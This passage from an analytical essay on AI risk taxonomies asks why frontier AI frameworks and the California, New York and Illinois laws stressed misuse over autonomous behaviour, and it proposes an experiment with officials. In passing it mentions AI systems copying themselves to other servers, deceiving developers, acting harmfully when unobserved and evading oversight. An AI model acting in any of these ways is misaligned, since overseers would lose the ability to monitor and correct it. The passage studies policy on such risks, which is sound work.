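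Ease of measurement is one explanation for the companies' emphasis on misuse. A company can give two groups of novices the same laboratory problem, let one group use the model and the other only a search engine, and compare their results. No equally simple experiment shows whether a model would pursue something harmful when it believed it was unobserved. OpenAI's requirement that risks be measurable is direct evidence that measurability affected at least one framework. But measurability can't be the whole explanation, because testers can measure whether a model is *able* to copy itself to another server about as easily as whether it can hack a bank. That is one reason the companies included autonomy in 2023. The difficulty of measurement explains much better why the frameworks neglected a system's tendencies than why they favored misuse.

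Familiarity is another possible explanation. Governments had experts, treaties and budgets for biological weapons and hacking long before language models existed. An official who hears that AI could help someone make nerve gas knows whom to consult, but may not know whom to ask about an agent that might deceive its developer. This fits the reasons the British government gave for the new name. It would also explain why bias was left out, since ministries that fight crime and terrorism don't usually deal with problems such as bias in lending. But familiarity doesn't explain why OpenAI moved nuclear weapons, the most familiar of all, off its main list.

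Politics also had an effect in New York. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act with a memorandum objecting that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of its text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The compromise replaced much of the bill's text with California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the maximum penalties fell by nine tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

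The rule about autonomous behaviour disappeared in this exchange. The governor objected to the bill as a whole, and the penalties fell for every kind of violation. A wish to match California and ask less of developers explains the change, without any belief that models are passive. Developers might also have disliked the rule itself, since an agent takes hundreds of small steps that no user specifically requested.

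National politics had a similar effect. Britain renamed its institute days after a summit in Paris at which the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he was there to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. In June 2025 the American government removed the word "safety" from the name of its institute and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The focus on demonstrable risks fits both the political explanation and the one about measurement, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

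### Looking for the taxonomy's own effect

The taxonomy influenced some of the wording of California's SB 53. The bill's findings, the preamble giving the legislature's reasons, mention catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions". These are two of the three headings in the *International AI Safety Report*, first published in January 2025. An analysis for the California Legislature quotes the bill's supporters, who cited a report by the governor's working group as a source on hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The findings list the same three examples after "malicious uses and malfunctions", so researchers' examples entered the law along with their categories.

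But wording in a preamble may not affect anyone's duties. New York's amended act copies the Californian finding only as far as "catastrophic risks", leaving out malicious uses, malfunctions and all three examples, and the Illinois act has no findings at all. All three acts still define catastrophic risk in essentially the same way, so the sentence that mentions the taxonomy makes no difference to what a developer has to do.

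This doesn't rule out an earlier influence. California's drafters might have arrived at their three types of conduct by considering misuse first and malfunction second, and New York and Illinois could then have adopted the types without that reasoning. But the types don't correspond neatly to those two categories. The definition covers an unsupervised cyberattack whether it begins with a criminal's order or with an agent's own choice of means.

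Drafting records would be better evidence than finished laws. If a committee had struck out a provision on autonomous agents because "accidents" already covered them, that would show that the remedy claim held in that legislature. The claim would also hold for a company that received a warning about an agent's behaviour, filed it under accidents, and sent it to a team that could only run more tests. One could also use these records to check Zwetsloot and Dafoe's suggestion that the two-way division draws policymakers to the last step before a harm.

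Timing could also help show whether the taxonomy or measurement led a company to add safeguards. It would favour the taxonomy if a company adopted a separate category for misalignment and added safeguards against it soon afterwards, with no new test results or incidents in between. The closest case is Google DeepMind, which published its threshold for evading oversight two months before Shah and colleagues published their four areas of risk. But the same company produced both documents while models were becoming more capable, so the same evidence could have prompted both.

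An experiment would separate these causes better. Researchers could give all the officials the same accounts of the break-in and of a self-driving car crash, each making clear what the system was pursuing. Half the officials would file each event on a form with boxes for misuse and accident. The others would have a third box for harm that a system causes in pursuit of its own objective. All of them would then choose from the same list of remedies.

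If the forms changed the remedies officials recommended for the break-in but not for the crash, that would be good evidence that the taxonomy matters, since politics, familiarity and ease of measurement would be the same for both groups. If officials whose form had only two boxes ticked "accident" but still recommended access controls, the label would look harmless. If 40% of one group and 60% of the other chose access controls, the researchers would need about 97 officials in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

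The third box might simply remind people of a remedy they would have thought of themselves with another ten minutes. Legislators have months, and they have lawyers and lobbyists who are paid to notice what a draft leaves out. So even if an effect appeared on the forms, anyone blaming the taxonomy for a gap in the law would also need to find that effect in the drafting records.
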